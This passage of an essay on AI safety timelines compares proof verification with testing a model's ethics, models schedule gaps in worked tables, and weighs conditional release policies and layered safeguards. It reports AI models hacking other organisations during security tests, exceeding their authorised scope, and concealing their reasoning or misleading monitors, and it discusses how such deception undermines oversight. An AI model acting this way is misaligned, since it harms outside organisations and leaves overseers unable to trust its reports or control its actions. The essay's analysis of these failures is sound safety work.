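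Both of the rules that gave 98.8 per cent assume that the future will resemble the past. In mathematics it didn't, because AI began doing mathematics too. A problem's age is evidence of how well it resisted the people and tools already tried on it, but much weaker evidence of how it will fare against a better tool. The same could be true in safety research, where AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. If that is right, the slow progress on adversarial images since 2013 may be a poor guide to the next two years.

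The best reply is that mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Alpöge's proof is a computer file of 17 million lines, and he admitted that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still certified it in about a day. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Mathlib is its shared library of mathematics. The table compares the four things the communities checked with the nearest equivalents for a model's ethics.

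| What they checked | How they did it | Nearest equivalent for trained ethics |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is the right one | Experts had already vetted a formal version of the hypothesis | No formal statement of ethical behaviour exists, and people disagree about what it should contain |
| The file compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result | Others can repeat a test, but a model may behave differently each time |
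| The file proves that statement | Two independent tools compared them | A test samples some situations, and nobody can compare them with all the situations a model will meet |
| Every step is valid | Several independent programs checked the proof | The judge is often another AI model, which may share the tested model's blind spots |

Two of the checking programs also come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the file, so malicious code in the original could not affect them. A model taking an ethics test isn't inert, since it may recognise the test.

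This reply has limits, because much safety work can be checked. We can test whether a jailbreak works, so AI can search for jailbreaks as persistently as it searches for proofs. The same is true of faults in ordinary software. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that AI is finding faults on this scale across the industry.

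The remaining work, which needs judgement, limits the total speed-up. Suppose reliable built-in ethics would take five years of research at the old pace, with three years on work whose results can be checked and two on work that needs judgement. If AI makes the checkable work ten times as fast, the total falls to 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 years. Making it a hundred times as fast saves only about another three months. To meet a two-year deadline, the company would also have to speed up the work that needs judgement, on which Leike's team reported little progress.

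Informed people disagree about how large that part is. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if developers used it to improve alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, doubts that a year or two would be enough to work out, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI accelerating the research. These positions are closer than they look, since developers could greatly reduce a risk without being highly confident that they had removed it. But Amodei also says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

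There is some early evidence on whether mathematical ability carries over to safety research. The Riemann proof came from an unreleased research version of Claude, so Anthropic has had at least one system of that quality to work on its own safety problems. Yet Mills reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have found no technical solution for controlling their most advanced models. The companies have had these models only a short time, but this suggests that safety problems won't be solved as quickly as conjectures were.

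### When capability is early and safety is late

Two moderate errors in a plan can add up to a serious one. Suppose a company starts work in January 2027 on AI agents that will run an electricity network without supervision. It expects the agents to have reliable built-in ethics in 30 months and to be capable of the job in 36, which leaves six months to spare. The table shows what happens if these estimates are wrong.

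| What happens | Agents capable | Ethics reliable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | January 2030 | July 2029 | 6 months to spare |
| Capability takes a quarter less time | April 2029 | July 2029 | 3 months without the safeguard |
| Ethics takes half as long again | January 2030 | October 2030 | 9 months without it |
| Both errors occur | April 2029 | October 2030 | 18 months without it |
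| AI speeds up both by a quarter | April 2029 | November 2028 | About 4½ months to spare |

One error alone would leave a gap of three months, and the other a gap of nine. Both together would leave a gap of 18 months rather than 12, the sum of the two, because the company can use its six spare months only once. A manager who tests the plan against one problem at a time will therefore underestimate the danger.

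The last row is the hopeful case, in which whatever brings capability forward also speeds up safety research. Safety research doesn't have to speed up as much as capability does. If the agents are ready in April 2029, ethics research needs to finish in 27 months instead of 30, which is only a tenth less time. The problem arises when AI speeds up the checkable work that makes agents capable but leaves the rest of safety research at about the same pace.

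### Dates and conditions

A plan built on dates would put the agents in charge of the network on a set date, or as soon as they were capable. A plan built on conditions would wait until the agents passed certain tests. If both errors occurred, the conditions would keep the agents from taking charge until October 2030. The company would lose 18 months of sales because of the error in the schedule, but the public would not be exposed to 18 months of risk.

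Mathur cites Amodei's estimates that leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A company that waited 18 months while its competitors did not would lose its lead over both US and Chinese rivals, so it would have a strong incentive to decide that the agents had passed.

The main developers' frameworks already rely more on conditions than on dates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began in September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and it gives no year by which those safeguards must exist. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the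 "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI slowed the release, and when it announced a broad launch in September, it initially limited the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Conditions have also stopped a release altogether. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later and has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, but OpenAI said it was also easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. A condition protects against the failures it covers, and other failures can get worse while the developer works on those.

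In its latest delay, Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with progress on safety by then, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Combining a date with a condition is sensible, because Anthropic has to decide in January whether to start but can still wait if safety progress is inadequate, although the company itself judges whether that progress is enough.

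Developers can also change the conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising its framework after Astra neared the critical threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July and now includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Revisions don't always weaken a framework, and OpenAI had good reason to change its rules after learning that its models could break into another company. Still, a condition is a much weaker commitment than it appears if the developer can rewrite it under commercial pressure.

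Many conditions also apply too late, because they govern a model's release and much of the trouble in 2026 came from models still in testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google hacked other organisations, several of them during security tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. If each hack took one run, a random sample of 10,000 runs would have had about an 80 per cent chance of missing all three.

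Mills's report on the models that Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back illustrates the same gap. Many employees think these models can't be released safely. Some believe the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, which would satisfy any condition on release while the company kept using them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already using one unreleased model heavily for coding and data generation in August. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Amodei now wants the law to require risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally.

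Amodei also proposes a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. The rule depends on neither a deadline nor a safety test, so nobody would have to agree on whether the model was ethical. Lifland calls the idea promising, but his group's modelling suggests that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

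The same modelling gives a much lower value to Anthropic's six-week delay. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei considers six weeks substantial, given how close the leading companies are. Both could be right, because research continues during the delay. Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over a rival in six weeks, with little effect on when the industry reaches a dangerous level of capability.

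### One safeguard or several

A plan is also more likely to be ready on time if it would still work with any one of its safeguards missing. Suppose the electricity company is working on built-in ethics, a monitor that watches what the agents do, and a system in which engineers approve every irreversible action. Each has a 70 per cent chance of being ready by July 2029, independently of the others.

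| What the plan needs by July 2029 | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|
| All three safeguards | 34% |
| Built-in ethics alone | 70% |
| Any two of the three | 78% |

Adding safeguards makes a plan less likely to meet its date if it requires all of them, and more likely if they can substitute for one another. The plan that needs any two safeguards is more likely to be on time than the one that relies on ethics alone, and it has a second safeguard if the first fails. But the company has to show that any two are enough, and the extra protection costs money. Constantin estimates the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

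The safeguards are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that behaves badly may also hide it. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. If a model's built-in ethics failed and it did this, the monitor would be less effective just when the company needed it. An engineer who reads the agent's explanation before approving an action could be misled in the same way.

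Restrictions on what a model can access are less affected by this problem. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems this autumn and resumed after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg. That step didn't require solving built-in ethics first. It would be much harder to do this with the agents running the electricity network, which have to be connected to the equipment they control.
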